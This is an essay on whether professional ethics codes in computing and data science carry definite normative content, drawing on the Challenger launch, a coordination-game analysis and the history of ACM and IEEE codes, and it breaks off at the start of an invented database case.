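# Professional ethics codes in computing and data science, and whether they can supply normative content

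## What a professional code is and what it would mean for one to have normative content

A professional code of ethics in computing is a public document in which a society of practitioners sets out how people who build software or analyse data should behave. Critics argue that such codes mainly define who counts as a professional, and rarely commit anyone to specific principles or definite obligations to society. Green (2018) makes roughly this argument in *Data Science as Political Action*, drawing on the media scholars Luke Stark and Anna Lauren Hoffmann, and gives as an example the advice that computer scientists "contribute to society and human well-being".

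Whether the charge is fair depends partly on how definite a code must be to have normative content. For this dispute, a code has normative content when its guidance on what people ought to do is definite enough to rule out some available action or to rank competing duties.

### Professions, societies and codes

Sociologists usually define a profession by features they can measure, such as high income and status, long education or an important social function, and they expect the definition to fit most professions rather than all. In the encyclopedia entry *Profession and Professionalism*, the philosopher Michael Davis proposes a stricter definition. People in one occupation form a profession when they organise voluntarily to earn a living by openly serving a moral ideal, and hold themselves to standards "beyond what law, market, and morality would otherwise require". Technical managers are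 well paid and well educated, so they pass most sociological tests, but Davis excludes them because they share no ideal and no common standards. He counts nurses as members of a profession, although they earn less than technical managers.

Davis's definition does not require a licence, which matters for computing, where most people work without one. *A Hippocratic Oath for Mathematicians?* (Müller, Chiodo and Franklin, 2022) gives actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, as an example of a fully professionalised field. Their professional bodies oversee their education, license and discipline them, and require them to keep training. The paper places computer science and artificial intelligence among the less professionalised fields, whose applications are very diverse and affect people far from the work.

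A professional society is an organisation that practitioners may join, and it is distinct from the profession itself. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the largest in computing, but plenty of programmers never join it. The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* for software engineers, written jointly with the ACM and published in 1999, applies to "anyone claiming to be or aspiring to be a software engineer", member or not, although a society can expel only its members.

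Sampford and Breakey's *Ethics Codes* defines codes for professionals as official, public documents that set out obligations, standards and principles. Davis calls the code the most general of a profession's documents, which also include those on education, admission and discipline. Here, a professional code means a statement of principles or rules that a professional society addresses to its members or to everyone in the occupation.

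A professional code binds people because they have claimed a title, whereas a law binds everyone within its reach and is enforced by courts. Davis argues that claiming the title creates a real obligation. Someone who truthfully says "I am an engineer" gets work partly because clients expect engineers to meet certain standards. An engineer who takes the work and then skimps on those standards exploits a cooperative practice he or she joined freely, which is cheating and so wrong on anybody's morality. The agreement among practitioners therefore binds them morally in ways that it does not bind outsiders. The code and the law sometimes conflict. Clause 6.06 of the software engineers' code requires them to obey the laws governing their work unless, in exceptional circumstances, compliance would go against the public interest, and ACM (2018) makes a comparable exception for compelling ethical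 reasons.

An employer's policy is narrower than a professional code. The employer writes it for its own staff and can change it at will, and it no longer applies to them when they leave. A professional code still applies when practitioners change jobs, and they can cite it against an employer. For example, clause 5.11 of the IEEE Computer Society code forbids managers to ask an engineer to do anything inconsistent with the code.

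Moral philosophers argue for their conclusions, whereas a code mostly records conclusions without the argument. Green distinguishes academic ethics from "tech-ethics-in-practice", the ethics that the technology sector applies in codes, principles and courses. The two are often confused, but showing that a code is empty does not discredit moral philosophy, nor does a defence of ethics as a discipline justify any code.

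### Values, principles and rules

Codes mix several kinds of statement. *Value pluralism in research integrity* (Peels, de Ridder et al., 2019) defines a value as a quality that makes something good or worth wanting. Honesty and privacy are values, but a bare list of them leaves open what anyone has to do. Norms prescribe or forbid conduct. The paper uses "principle" and "rule" interchangeably for norms, and its examples range from "do the right thing" to an instruction about citation style. *A Critical Interpretive Review of the Theoretical Literature Related to Healthcare Codes* (Essex, Mainey et al., 2025), which covers twenty-four theoretical papers, takes a finer distinction from Banks that is more useful here, between principles, which state in general terms how a professional should behave, and rules, which direct what the professional must do or avoid.

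Privacy appears in the IEEE Computer Society code at each of these levels. Privacy itself is the value. Clause 3.12 states the principle that engineers shall work to develop software that respects the privacy of the people it will affect. Clause 1.03 is closer to a rule. Engineers may approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe, passes appropriate tests and, among other things, does not diminish privacy. The condition applies to a particular act, approval, and an engineer who has not looked into the matter cannot approve the software and comply. The clause still leaves room for interpretation, because people can argue about what diminishes privacy and the words "as appropriate" at the head of the list qualify every clause in it.

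An earlier draft graded such statements explicitly. Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson (1997), in *Software Engineering Code of Ethics*, described three levels, labelled "aspire", "expect" and "demand". Aspirations require a great deal of judgement, while demands are closest to current technical practice and can be as specific as a measurable requirement. The 1999 text dropped the labels.

The contrast between aspirational and regulatory codes depends more on what happens after a breach. An aspirational code states ideals to guide judgement and carries few or no penalties, while a regulatory code consists of rules whose breach somebody can investigate and punish. Frankel drew this distinction in 1989 and also identified an educational type, intended to help practitioners understand and interpret what they do. The types differ by degree, and *Examining the professional codes of design organisations*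 explains that Frankel expected a single code to show all three. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) has a regulatory process. Under its *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints*, anyone can lodge a complaint against a member, and a disciplinary committee can impose sanctions if the complaint is substantiated.

Davis (2007), who took part in writing the software engineers' code, reports in *Eighteen rules for writing a code of professional ethics* that the drafters tried to separate aspirational provisions from mandatory ones and failed. They could agree on what it was reasonable to ask of an engineer, but not on what they should tell engineers to consider beyond that. Sorting provisions into "enforceable" and "unenforceable" worked no better, because everyone rejected formal discipline but assumed that engineers would enforce the code informally, by telling a colleague that she was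 breaking it. Davis concludes that the only workable distinction is between rules that conscience or peer pressure enforces and law-like rules with a procedure for enforcing them.

The word "standards" is also ambiguous. According to *A conceptual analysis of ethics codes*, it can mean the least that every practitioner must do or the ideal towards which practitioners should strive. The same sentence in a code can often be read either way, even though falling short of an ideal is not unusual and falling below a minimum may be misconduct.

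### Four questions for reading a clause

It helps to ask first whether a clause rules out an option that someone might really take. Hardly anyone in a design meeting proposes to harm the public for its own sake, so a ban on doing so excludes nothing under consideration. A practical test is to imagine two colleagues who disagree about releasing a product. If both could quote the clause in their own favour, it is vague, however sincerely they endorse it. The verb is a poor guide to how strict a clause is. In the IEEE Computer Society code, "shall" is sometimes followed by nothing firmer than "strive". Conversely, after critics called a draft code for Australian doctors too prescriptive, the final version had milder wording, but *Normative lessons* judges its implicit obligations to be just as prescriptive.

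Duties can also conflict, and a practitioner then needs to know which takes priority. An engineer may owe an employer confidentiality and owe the public a warning about the same defect. Peels and colleagues, who looked at research-integrity codes from six continents, found that codes typically leave such conflicts unresolved. The software engineers' code is clearer on one point, since it puts the public before the employer. Engineers must serve their client and employer in ways "consistent with the public interest", and the preamble makes the health, safety and welfare of the public primary. Engineers must still use their own judgement to weigh one part of the public against another, such as the users who gain from a product against the bystanders who lose by it.

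It matters to whom a professional owes a duty. No particular person can claim a duty owed to "society", whereas the people whose records a company holds have grounds to complain if a duty owed to them is breached, and might sometimes agree to waive it. The software engineers' code groups several of its principles by relationship, with separate headings for the public, clients and employers, and colleagues.

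The remaining element is the reason for each rule. O'Donohue, one of the critics Essex and colleagues discuss, objects that a reader could ask "Why?" of any statement in the American psychologists' code, and that the code offers neither argument nor evidence in reply. This omission matters in practice because a reader who knows why a rule exists can judge whether it covers a case its drafters never imagined, and can say where the rule goes wrong.

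A clause gets its normative content by excluding an option or ranking duties. If it also names a beneficiary and states a reason, that content is easier to apply and to challenge.

Take an invented clause of a familiar kind:

> Data professionals should remain mindful of the wider effects of their work and strive to use data for good.

And an invented rival:

> A data professional shall not release a model that scores people for credit until someone outside the team has measured its error rates for each group it will score. The professional owes this duty to the people scored, and it overrides a client's deadline.

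Suppose a bank wants a lending model running by Friday, and nobody has checked whether it misjudges older applicants more often than younger ones. An analyst who releases it, reasoning that faster loans help people, can claim to have been mindful and to have used data for good, and so can a colleague who refuses. The "mindful" clause fails on all four counts: it doesn't rule out either choice, provide a way to weigh the bank's deadline against the applicants' interests, identify anyone to whom the effort to be mindful is owed, or give a reason for making that effort.

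The testing clause forbids the Friday release, puts testing ahead of the deadline, and establishes that the duty is owed to the applicants. But it gives no reason for the duty, and that matters as soon as the case changes a little. Whether the duty extends to a model that scores tenants depends on why it exists for borrowers. The reason might be that a wrong score does them serious harm, or that they cannot inspect the model themselves. The clause also doesn't fully rank testing against other duties. To measure errors by ethnic group, the tester needs data on ethnicity, and a duty of privacy may weigh against collecting it.

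A clause can do well on these questions and still be a bad rule. The testing clause sets no limit on how unequal the errors may be, so a team could record a very large gap and still release the model. The clause "Members shall never criticise a colleague's work in public" is definite, but it may protect members at the public's expense.

Reading clauses one at a time is also somewhat unfair. The preamble to the IEEE Computer Society code warns against using its parts in isolation, and a clause that sets no priorities may get them from the preamble. Essex and colleagues argue that critics have to decide what a code should do before counting its shortcomings. The "mindful" clause, for example, might be acceptable as a statement of an ideal but would be useless as the basis for a disciplinary hearing.

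### Vagueness, enforcement and the wrong audience

Critics often complain all at once that codes are vaguely worded, unenforced and addressed to the wrong people. Green makes versions of all three complaints within a few pages. The complaints are logically independent, so fixing one may not fix the others.

Vagueness is a fault in a clause's wording, which a drafter can fix by rewriting it. The invented testing clause is much less vague than its rival but equally unenforced, since no society backs it and it carries no penalty. A committee with the power to expel members can also enforce a vague clause, though members may then learn what it means only when the committee decides their case.

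Enforcing a code requires institutions that can take complaints, investigate them, and impose penalties that matter to the person punished. Expulsion from a professional association may not matter much to a programmer who can work without belonging to one. Stronger penalties can also affect what a code says. Davis warns that people who expect formal discipline may oppose provisions they would otherwise have supported, and that drafters writing for a licensing board may have to tolerate conduct they could forbid in a code meant only to guide individuals. Davis thinks this largely explains why, of the two leading American engineering codes, the one designed for state licensing boards is less demanding.

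The complaint about audience applies even to an exact and strictly enforced code, because the code may not bind the person who makes the decision. If the analyst refuses to release the lending model, the bank may simply give the job to someone else. The objections that Essex and colleagues collect include that codes concentrate on the individual and seldom record any duties that employers or clients owe in return. The software engineers' code partly addresses this. Its fifth principle forbids managers to punish anyone for raising ethical concerns, but it covers only those who manage software engineers. Green extends the point beyond the workplace. A tool that predicts reoffending could meet every standard of accuracy and fairness and still entrench injustice by lending legitimacy to the practices it serves. Tighter duties for the engineers who build such a tool would not bind the officials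 who decide to use it.

Treating the complaints as one also makes evidence about codes hard to interpret. A developer who studies a code and then behaves as before may have found nothing definite in it, feared no penalty, or had no say in the decision.

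## 1957 to 1996: What sociologists and philosophers said a code is for

Between the 1950s and the 1990s, sociologists mostly explained professional codes by the status they give an occupation. Philosophers debated whether a code could give an individual practitioner a reason to act, drawing mainly on examples from engineering, medicine and law. The ACM adopted its 1972 and 1992 codes during this debate.

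### Codes and the standing of an occupation

Ernest Greenwood, writing for social workers in *Attributes of a Profession* (1957), listed five things that professions have to a greater degree than other occupations: systematic theory, authority over clients, the community's approval, a code of ethics and a culture of their own. A code is therefore one sign by which an observer can recognize a profession. Greenwood also thought that codes help professions keep their privileges. A group with a monopoly over some kind of work could abuse it. By publishing a code, the group puts its commitment to public welfare on record and so keeps the public's confidence.

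Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, compared the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical order of events. People start doing the work full time, set up training schools and link them to universities, form local and then national associations, and win legal protection. They adopt a formal code last. Newer occupations often depart from this order, and Wilensky attributes this to power struggles and the pursuit of status. If so, an occupation that adopts a code early may be seeking a standing it has not yet achieved by other means. Wilensky (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, was astonished at how many leaders of professional associations had read the article and asked for help in achieving professional status.

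Wilensky discounted both the sociologists who took professional ideals at face value and critics such as C. Wright Mills, who saw little in them besides the defence of privilege. Data on 490 professors, lawyers and engineers suggested that working in a bureaucracy may weaken professionals' ideal of service more than it threatens their autonomy. This matters for engineers because most work for large organisations.

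In a 1983 comparison of professional codes, the sociologist Andrew Abbott identified five regularities. Every profession has codes, and ethics correlates with status within the profession. Enforcement depends on how visible an offence is. The rules concern individuals, and they emphasise obligations between colleagues. Functionalists explained such patterns by society's need to trust experts whose work it cannot judge. Monopoly theorists explained them by the members' interest in limiting competition. Abbott added that ethics directly confers status among both colleagues and outsiders. His book *The System of Professions* (1988) describes occupations as competing for jurisdiction, meaning recognised control over a kind of work. A reputation for ethics helps an occupation defend its claim to jurisdiction.

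In all three accounts, the function of a code is to support professional identity. Greenwood says a code helps show that an occupation is a profession, Wilensky places it at the end of the process of becoming one, and Abbott says it raises the standing of the group and of people within it. None of these functions requires any particular rule, so a code of empty sentences could perform them as long as the public believed it.

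The early history of engineering codes partly supports this. In their teaching module *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, begun in 1986, the philosophers Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992) quote the engineer A. G. Christie, who complained in 1922 that people failed to recognise engineers as professionals because engineers had no rules like those of doctors and lawyers. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers had adopted a code in 1912. It made the interests of clients and employers the engineer's first professional obligation, and the engineer's duties to the public amounted to little more than spreading accurate information about engineering.

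A group's motive for adopting a code doesn't determine what the code contains. An occupation seeking status might write strict rules because the public would not believe lenient ones. Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that mere imitation of lawyers, who adopted a national code in 1908, doesn't easily explain why engineers copied the code but not the licensing or enforcement, or why they cared so much about the code's details. They also doubt that engineers wrote their codes to win privileges from society, because the early codes devoted much space to how engineers should treat one another, which society had little reason to care about.

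This last objection is weaker than it looks, because those who think codes serve a monopoly can easily explain those rules. A ban on taking over another engineer's job protects whoever already has the job. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding in the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which the society had defended as protecting public safety.

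### Ladd, Luegenbiehl and the case against codes

In *The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics: An Intellectual and Moral Confusion* (1980), the philosopher John Ladd argues against writing such codes at all. He describes ethics as open-ended reflection, in which people examine principles and argue about them. A principle has authority for someone who has weighed the reasons for it, and a professional association cannot supply those reasons by voting. If the association attaches penalties to its principles, it has made something more like law. Ladd concludes that imposing principles on people in the name of ethics contradicts ethics itself, which presumes that they are autonomous.

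Ladd also argues that professionals have the same moral duties as everyone else, and that joining a profession doesn't give them a different moral status. On his view, a code of ethics therefore either repeats duties its readers already have as human beings or claims an authority that no association has.

Heinz Luegenbiehl raised a more practical objection in 1983, arguing that engineers are supposed to use their own judgement and that a code that expects obedience interferes with that. He proposed replacing codes with guides to ethical decision-making. His later module with Davis defends codes but includes a five-step guide of this kind: identify the ethical issues, decide whether they are professional ones, list the options, evaluate them and review the reasoning. To find the issues, engineers can ask whether the act puts anyone else at risk, whether it would be acceptable as general practice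 among engineers, and whether they would mind people knowing about it.

One of the module's cases illustrates the difference between a short code and detailed guidelines. Jade Glitz sits on the board of an engineering society. Its president tells her that he has bribed officials for years to get contracts, and that most consultants in his state do the same. The short code of the Accreditation Board for Engineering and Technology (ABET) gives her only general duties to protect the public and uphold the honour of the profession. ABET's longer guidelines forbid payments to secure work. They also require engineers who have reason to suspect a violation to report it in writing to the proper authority, so she has to report him if her society has adopted them.

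Without them, Glitz can reason that if such bribery were normal, the best-qualified engineers would win fewer contracts and the public would be less safe. Luegenbiehl and Davis think she would then decide to report the president anyway, since only the government can root out corruption on that scale. Another engineer might sincerely decide that telling him to stop giving bribes is enough. A guide allows that choice, and Glitz has a motive to make it because she likes him.

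In *What Are Codes of Ethics For?* (1996), the philosopher Judith Lichtenberg answers Ladd's objection about autonomy. She agrees that people's motives matter, but thinks that for most purposes we care mainly about what they do. Laws against murder infringe autonomy too, and nobody counts that as an objection to them. If Ladd's complaint is only about the word "ethics", we can call the document a code of conduct and lose nothing important. A code creates a presumption in favour of complying, but a professional who has thought about a rule and rejects it can refuse openly, as a conscientious objector would.

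Ladd's other point is that an engineering society has no special expertise in morals. Davis's theory doesn't require any, because the society only has to establish what engineers can expect of one another.

### The Challenger launch as a coordination problem

Davis set out this theory in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), and the module he wrote with Luegenbiehl makes the same case at length. Both use the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example. Robert Lund was vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. On 27 January 1986 he presided over a meeting of engineers who unanimously recommended against launching the next morning, when the temperature would be close to freezing. They were worried about the O-rings that sealed the joints between the booster segments. The rings had eroded on earlier flights, and the erosion was worst on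 the coldest day. The company had done almost no testing below 40°F (about 4°C).

NASA wanted to launch but would not without Thiokol's approval, and it urged Lund's boss, Jerald Mason, to reconsider. Mason, who was also an engineer, looked at the evidence again and decided the rings should hold. Another vice-president was ready to sign the approval, but only if Lund agreed. Lund repeated his objections. Mason then asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer, and Lund changed his mind. An O-ring failed during the launch, and all seven people on board died.

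To explain what was wrong with Mason's request, Luegenbiehl and Davis imagine engineering without any shared rule about safety. Now and then an employer would ask an engineer to do something profitable that endangered other people. The engineer could object only on personal grounds, and the employer might regard these scruples as a defect, like a tendency to make errors, and find someone else. Every engineer therefore has a reason to want all engineers to put safety first. A code is a convention that they will do so, described in the module as a "contract between professionals". It lets an engineer refuse on professional grounds and reasonably expect other engineers to refuse too.

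Suppose an employer needs one engineer's signature on a dangerous launch and can ask a second engineer if the first refuses. Both care about safety and about keeping their jobs. The payoffs below are the first engineer's, with numbers invented for illustration, and the second engineer's mirror them.

| | The second engineer would refuse | The second engineer would sign |
|---|---|---|
| **The first refuses** | 3 (no launch, job safe) | 0 (launch goes ahead, job lost) |
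| **The first signs** | 2 (launch goes ahead, job safe) | 2 (launch goes ahead, job safe) |

Both engineers do best if both refuse. But an engineer who expects the other to sign does better to sign too, so both signing is also stable. If the first engineer thinks the second would refuse with probability *p*, refusing is worth 3*p* on average and signing is worth 2, so refusing is better only when *p* is greater than two-thirds. A code that engineers generally follow can raise *p* above that level without changing anyone's values.

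Lichtenberg describes the same effect in terms of motivation. People are more willing to do something the more difference it makes and the less they lose by it, and coordination can change both. An engineer who refuses to go along with a launch loses a job without stopping it if no one else refuses, but if everyone does, the launch stops and the engineer stays employed.

The condition is demanding. If the employer can turn to five other engineers, any one of whom could sign, and each would refuse independently with the same probability, that probability has to exceed about 92 per cent for the condition to hold. Lund was in a better position, because the launch could not go ahead the next morning without his agreement. The danger to him came later, if Thiokol replaced him or NASA looked for a more agreeable supplier. If stopping the launch and losing his job is worth 1 to him rather than 0,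 he should refuse when he thinks other engineers are more likely than not to support him.

Expectations are not enough if an engineer can gain by signing after a colleague has refused. Suppose that doing so brings a promotion and is worth 4. Each engineer then does better by signing, whatever the other does, and the coordination problem has become a prisoner's dilemma. A code needs some penalty in this case, though not necessarily a formal one. If lost respect and lost work reduce the 4 to 2.5, refusing together is stable again. Luegenbiehl and Davis mention that other engineers might refuse to have anything to do with Lund, and that the government might bar him from projects it funds.

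However, they rely mainly on fairness. Lund could defend his decision only by appealing to his own interests and Thiokol's. He could not accept that defence from engineers in general, because if they all used it, engineers would stop putting safety first, and he had good reason to want that practice to survive. By making an exception of himself, he let down the engineers whose conduct had made it possible to say no to an employer.

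Luegenbiehl and Davis acknowledge that the argument depends on engineers generally acting as the code requires, whether or not they know it exists. Otherwise, Lund has no professional reason to follow the code. Luegenbiehl and Davis take the unanimous recommendation of Lund's own engineers as evidence that engineers did act this way. That is only one case, and it suggests that engineers' habits mattered more than the code's text. This condition is harder for an emerging profession such as data science to meet, because its first codes have no settled practice to record.

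The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that engineers and managers had come to accept O-ring damage as normal over several years. If so, a stronger convention of refusal might have helped on the night before the launch, but not on earlier occasions, when nobody saw a reason to refuse.

### What the codes required of Lund

Lund could have consulted a code that evening. ABET's required him to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public" and also to act as a faithful agent of his employer and client. The astronauts did not clearly belong to "the public", since they worked for Thiokol's client. The code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers was clearer about priorities, because it made the duty to employers subject to its other provisions and placed no such limit on the duty to protect the public. But it did not define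 the public either. The NSPE's longer code partly defined safety as conformity with accepted standards, but none existed for a design as new as Thiokol's O-rings.

The NSPE's 1954 code would have settled the question, because it required engineers to guard against dangers to "life, limb or property" on any work for which they were responsible, whoever was in danger. By 1986, the text was less definite on this point.

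Luegenbiehl and Davis define "the public" by asking what rational engineers would want it to mean. If it meant everyone equally, the duty would be too weak, because a hazard that harmed only children would not count. If it meant any person at all, engineers could never build an aeroplane or a tunnel, because each puts somebody at some risk. They settle on people who lack the information, training or time to protect themselves against what engineers do. On this reading, the astronauts were members of the public with respect to the O-rings, because nobody had told them about the problem, but not with respect to the ice on the boosters, which they knew about and could have refused to accept. Lund therefore had to refuse approval or insist that someone brief the crew and let them decide.

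This is a good argument, and it produces a definite instruction, but little of it is in the codes. Their ranking of the public above the employer is normative content, but readers still have to work out who the public is, through the kind of reflection that Ladd thought ethics consisted of.

### How a code can work without teaching anything

Lichtenberg argues that most people behave decently until temptation is strong or the harm seems slight, and that the disapproval of colleagues can then be enough to influence them. This is a reply to the familiar objection that good people don't need a code and bad people won't obey one, since most people are neither. Good people may also be unsure what to do when a problem is complicated, and can learn from a code that draws on many practitioners' experience.

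Lichtenberg suggests that a code can change how people describe their own conduct. She gives the example of a professor who regularly makes passes at students. He may know that it is wrong to exploit people in his charge, but never have thought of his own behaviour as exploitation. A rule that describes the behaviour makes this self-deception harder, even though he learns no new moral principle from it.

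A code can do this only if it is specific. The American Medical Association used to state that sexual misconduct violated patients' trust and was unethical. Lichtenberg calls this almost useless, because each doctor could assume that his own behaviour was something else. The later version expresses the same value but counts any sexual contact during the doctor–patient relationship as misconduct.

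Her evidence that redescription changes behaviour is less convincing. She points to the change in how men thought about sexual harassment, which she believes had probably declined. But the law and public opinion were changing at the same time, so it is hard to know how much any code contributed.

Codes also have what Lichtenberg calls an expressive function. When a group publicly acknowledges an obligation, its members take on more responsibility, even if they already had the obligation, and they can no longer plead ignorance. This is close to the sociologists' account, since the group is stating what its members stand for, but Lichtenberg thinks colleagues and outsiders can hold them to it.

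Frankel (1989), in *Professional codes*, traces codes to a tension between the professions' desire for autonomy and the public's demand for accountability. Frankel finds that codes have eight functions because they serve several interests. These functions include deterring misconduct, supporting members against outside pressure, improving the profession's reputation and preserving its entrenched biases. A more recent list by Laas, Davis and Hildt, in *Codes of Ethics and Ethical Guidelines*, is more favourable. Its first item is setting special standards where common sense or custom is no longer adequate, and it also includes courts' use of a code to decide what counts as reasonable care.

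These functions require different wording. A promise to serve humanity may be enough to improve a profession's reputation, but a member under pressure from an employer to do something wrong needs a rule that the employer will recognise as forbidding it. Frankel also values the process of writing a code because it helps practitioners reach a consensus. However, they can often agree more easily on a sentence that leaves their differences unresolved.

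### Whether a convention can create an obligation

Davis's theory explains why Lund could reasonably have refused. It is less clear that the convention is what made his approval wrong, since exposing seven people to a deadly risk without telling them seems wrong with or without a code.

Luegenbiehl and Davis reply that ordinary morality lets people give extra weight to their own interests and the interests of people close to them. A parent may drive a child to school even though the extra car slightly increases the danger to everyone else. An engineering code removes some of this freedom by requiring engineers to put the public's safety ahead of their own interests and their employer's. The point is sound for small risks, but the risk Lund faced in the Challenger case was large, so the convention mostly reinforced a duty he already had and would have made it easier to carry out.

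Other rules do seem to create duties. In the years before the First World War, the civil engineers' code forbade members to take any payment for a job except their stated charges to the client, while the electrical engineers' code allowed payments from suppliers if the client consented. Both are reasonable ways to keep an engineer honest. Until a group has chosen one, taking a supplier's payment with the client's consent is probably not wrong. Once civil engineers have chosen their rule and clients rely on it, a civil engineer who secretly takes a supplier's payment deceives the client and gains an unfair advantage over colleagues.

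The obligation in this example still depends on ordinary moral principles, such as honesty and fair play. Luegenbiehl and Davis compare it to an obligation that the law infers when someone accepts a benefit, in this case the benefit of claiming to be an engineer. They reject the idea that it comes from a promise, since Lund need never have joined a professional society or sworn anything, and they don't derive it from the wishes of society at large.

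Ladd could accept most of this, since it doesn't give engineers a separate morality any more than promising gives one to people who make promises. But his conclusion that codes are a confusion doesn't follow, because the same general principles can require different things of people in different practices.

A convention can also be bad. Luegenbiehl and Davis imagine a game in which players score points by shooting passers-by, and nobody has a duty to follow its rules. Professional conventions raise a milder form of the same problem. Lichtenberg uses limits on advertising as an example of helpful coordination, since a rule that restrains all competitors equally puts none of them at a disadvantage. But customers may be worse off if the limits make prices harder to compare. The payoffs to members look the same whether they have agreed to protect the public or their fees, so to tell the two agreements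 apart, one has to look at what the rule requires and how it affects people outside the profession.

### Whether identity and content compete

Critics who say that a code merely defines a profession assume that it can do so without committing anyone to much. That is true on the sociologists' accounts but not on Davis's. Luegenbiehl and Davis suggest that when Mason asked Lund to think like a manager, Lund should have answered that anyone who wanted a vice-president to think that way should not have hired an engineer. This answer works only if both men know that engineers put safety first. If "engineer" just meant someone with a degree and a respected title, Lund would have had no professional grounds for refusing.

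So a code can define an identity through its content, and the critics' contrast between the two need not hold. It may still hold for a particular code if members can claim the title without accepting any restriction they would notice.

The two aims can also conflict when people write a code, as American engineers found when they tried to unite their profession under one. In 1947 all eight major engineering organisations adopted or assented to the code of the Engineers' Council for Professional Development, ABET's predecessor, and by 1955 eighty-two national, state and local organisations had accepted at least large parts of it. But some also kept their own codes to preserve detailed provisions suited to their members' circumstances. They came to rely on these, and the common code slowly lost influence. Luegenbiehl and Davis observe that a short code is easier to get approved because its general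 wording hides disagreement about conduct.

The Council's revisions, completed in 1977, split the code into brief principles and canons and a separate set of guidelines. Most of the major organisations adopted the principles and canons at least in part, but they were free to leave out the guidelines, which contained the rule that would have required Glitz to report the bribery.

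## 1966 to 1999: Computing societies write, enforce and rewrite their codes

Computing societies had to choose between brief principles that nearly everyone could accept and detailed rules that required more of people, a choice that had already divided the engineers. The ACM tried advice in 1966, rules with penalties in 1972 and principles with explanations in 1992. It then wrote a far more detailed code for software engineers with the IEEE Computer Society, which appeared in 1999.

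### From advice to disciplinary rules

In November 1966 the ACM adopted its *Guidelines for Professional Conduct in Information Processing*, which divided a member's duties into those owed to the public, to employers and clients, and to other professionals. According to Müller's *The History of Digital Ethics* (2022), Donn Parker promoted professional ethics within computing over the next few years. The references in Parker's 1968 article *Rules of ethics in information processing* suggest that worries about misconduct and status went together from the start, much as the sociologists would have predicted. They include an October 1966 newspaper report about a computer expert accused of fixing his bank balance, an essay on the emergence of a profession, and another on whether the ACM had an identity crisis.

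The *Code of Professional Conduct* of 1972 went further. It took the form American lawyers had adopted in 1969, with canons that stated general principles, "ethical considerations" that described ideals, and disciplinary rules that bound every member. Anyone who broke a rule risked admonition, suspension or expulsion. One motive for the code appears in its preamble, reprinted in the textbook appendix *Codes of Ethics*, which makes public recognition of professional status depend partly on "adherence to a recognized Code of Professional Conduct". Under the five canons, members were to act with integrity, increase the competence and prestige of the profession, accept responsibility for their work, act with professional responsibility, and use their skills for human welfare.

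Some of the duties were specific. Bethel University's *ACM Ethical Standards* reproduces a paraphrase that an ACM subcommittee published for students. Members should not try to limit their liability for problems they brought on themselves. They had to explain the possible consequences if an employer or client overruled their professional judgement, and they had to tell the employer or client if they saw something that could harm people. This last rule required a programmer who noticed a danger to report it, but required nothing further if the manager ignored the warning.

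The most concrete passage concerned privacy. Members who handled data about individuals were to minimise the data collected, limit access to it, keep it secure, decide how long to retain it and dispose of it properly. A team could use this as a checklist. But the passage was an ethical consideration, introduced by the words "consider" and "seek", and so only an ideal. The ACM attached penalties to other provisions but not to this one.

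### Why the ACM stopped relying on punishment

The ACM replaced this code on 16 October 1992. Ronald Anderson, Deborah Johnson, Donald Gotterbarn and Judith Perrolle explained the change a few months later in *Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making*. They wrote that professional associations had used codes to establish their status or to convince the public that they deserved to regulate themselves. Self-regulation needed a way to deter misconduct, they explained, and the usual solution was a code combined with an ethics review board.

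According to the condensed version of the article by Kremer in *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, a set of University of Calgary course notes, the ACM and many other societies struggled to make such reviews work. They came to believe that self-regulation depends mostly on members' consensus and commitment. The new code was meant to state the ethical requirements that mattered to the group and to hold the profession accountable to the public. Its most important function was to help individuals make decisions.

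This is a good reason for giving up on a review board, but a weak one for making the rules more general. An association that cannot punish anyone can still tell its members exactly what they ought to do. The ACM's ethics committee later gave a different reason in *Making a Positive Impact* (2016). It recalled that the 1992 code had replaced specific rules about technologies, which might become outdated, with aspirations based on broad principles. The worry about outdated rules is reasonable in general, but it does not apply to the 1972 privacy list, which mentions no technology and would still be sensible advice today.

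The 1992 code contains 24 imperatives, each a personal commitment following the words "I will". Eight are general moral imperatives, such as avoiding harm and being honest. Another eight set out professional responsibilities, six concern people in leadership positions, and two deal with compliance. The ACM explained the leadership section by noting that most professional codes neglect the obligations of organisations, perhaps because they are written from the perspective of the individual member. Penalties remained, since the code could still serve as a basis for judging formal complaints, but judging complaints was now its secondary purpose. The preamble recommended thinking about fundamental principles over "reliance on detailed regulations".

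Comparable clauses from the two codes, and from the software engineers' code that followed, show how the wording changed.

| Subject | ACM, 1972 | ACM, 1992 | Software engineers, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | Use skills "for advancement of human welfare" | "Contribute to society and human well-being" | "Act consistently with the public interest" |
| Privacy | "Minimize the data collected", and four further steps | "Respect the privacy of others" | "Respect the privacy of those who will be affected" |
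| Quality | Systems that "adequately perform the intended functions" | "Strive to achieve the highest quality" | "Ensure adequate testing, debugging, and review" |

The wording on society hardly changed in 27 years, and none of the three phrases would settle an argument between colleagues. The 1992 code lost less detail on privacy than it appears, because each imperative came with guidelines, under which members were still to collect only the information they needed and to define how long they would keep it. The detail had moved from the clause to the commentary, so a reader who looked only at the imperatives would miss it. The change to the quality clause is harder to defend. Members need only "strive" under both ACM versions, but a customer can check whether a system performs adequately, whereas nobody can easily show that a developer failed to strive for the highest quality.

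The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), like the ACM, moved towards a shorter code. An earlier IEEE code forbade members to exchange gifts "of more than nominal value" with people who did business with their employers or clients. In August 1990 the IEEE approved a ten-point code that asked members "to reject bribery in all its forms". The new wording leaves more room for argument, though it sounds stricter. An engineer who accepts a weekend at a supplier's lodge can call it hospitality rather than a bribe, whereas the old rule depended only on what the weekend was worth.

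### Diane's database

Anderson and colleagues tested the new code on nine invented cases. In one, Diane runs a consulting business and is designing a database for a company's personnel office. It will hold performance evaluations, salaries and medical records used for insurance claims. The system will cost more than planned, so the client chooses a cheaper, less secure version. Diane thinks employees and outside hackers may be able to get into the records. She has explained the risks to the chief executive and the directors of computing and personnel, but all three are satisfied with less security. Should she refuse to build it?

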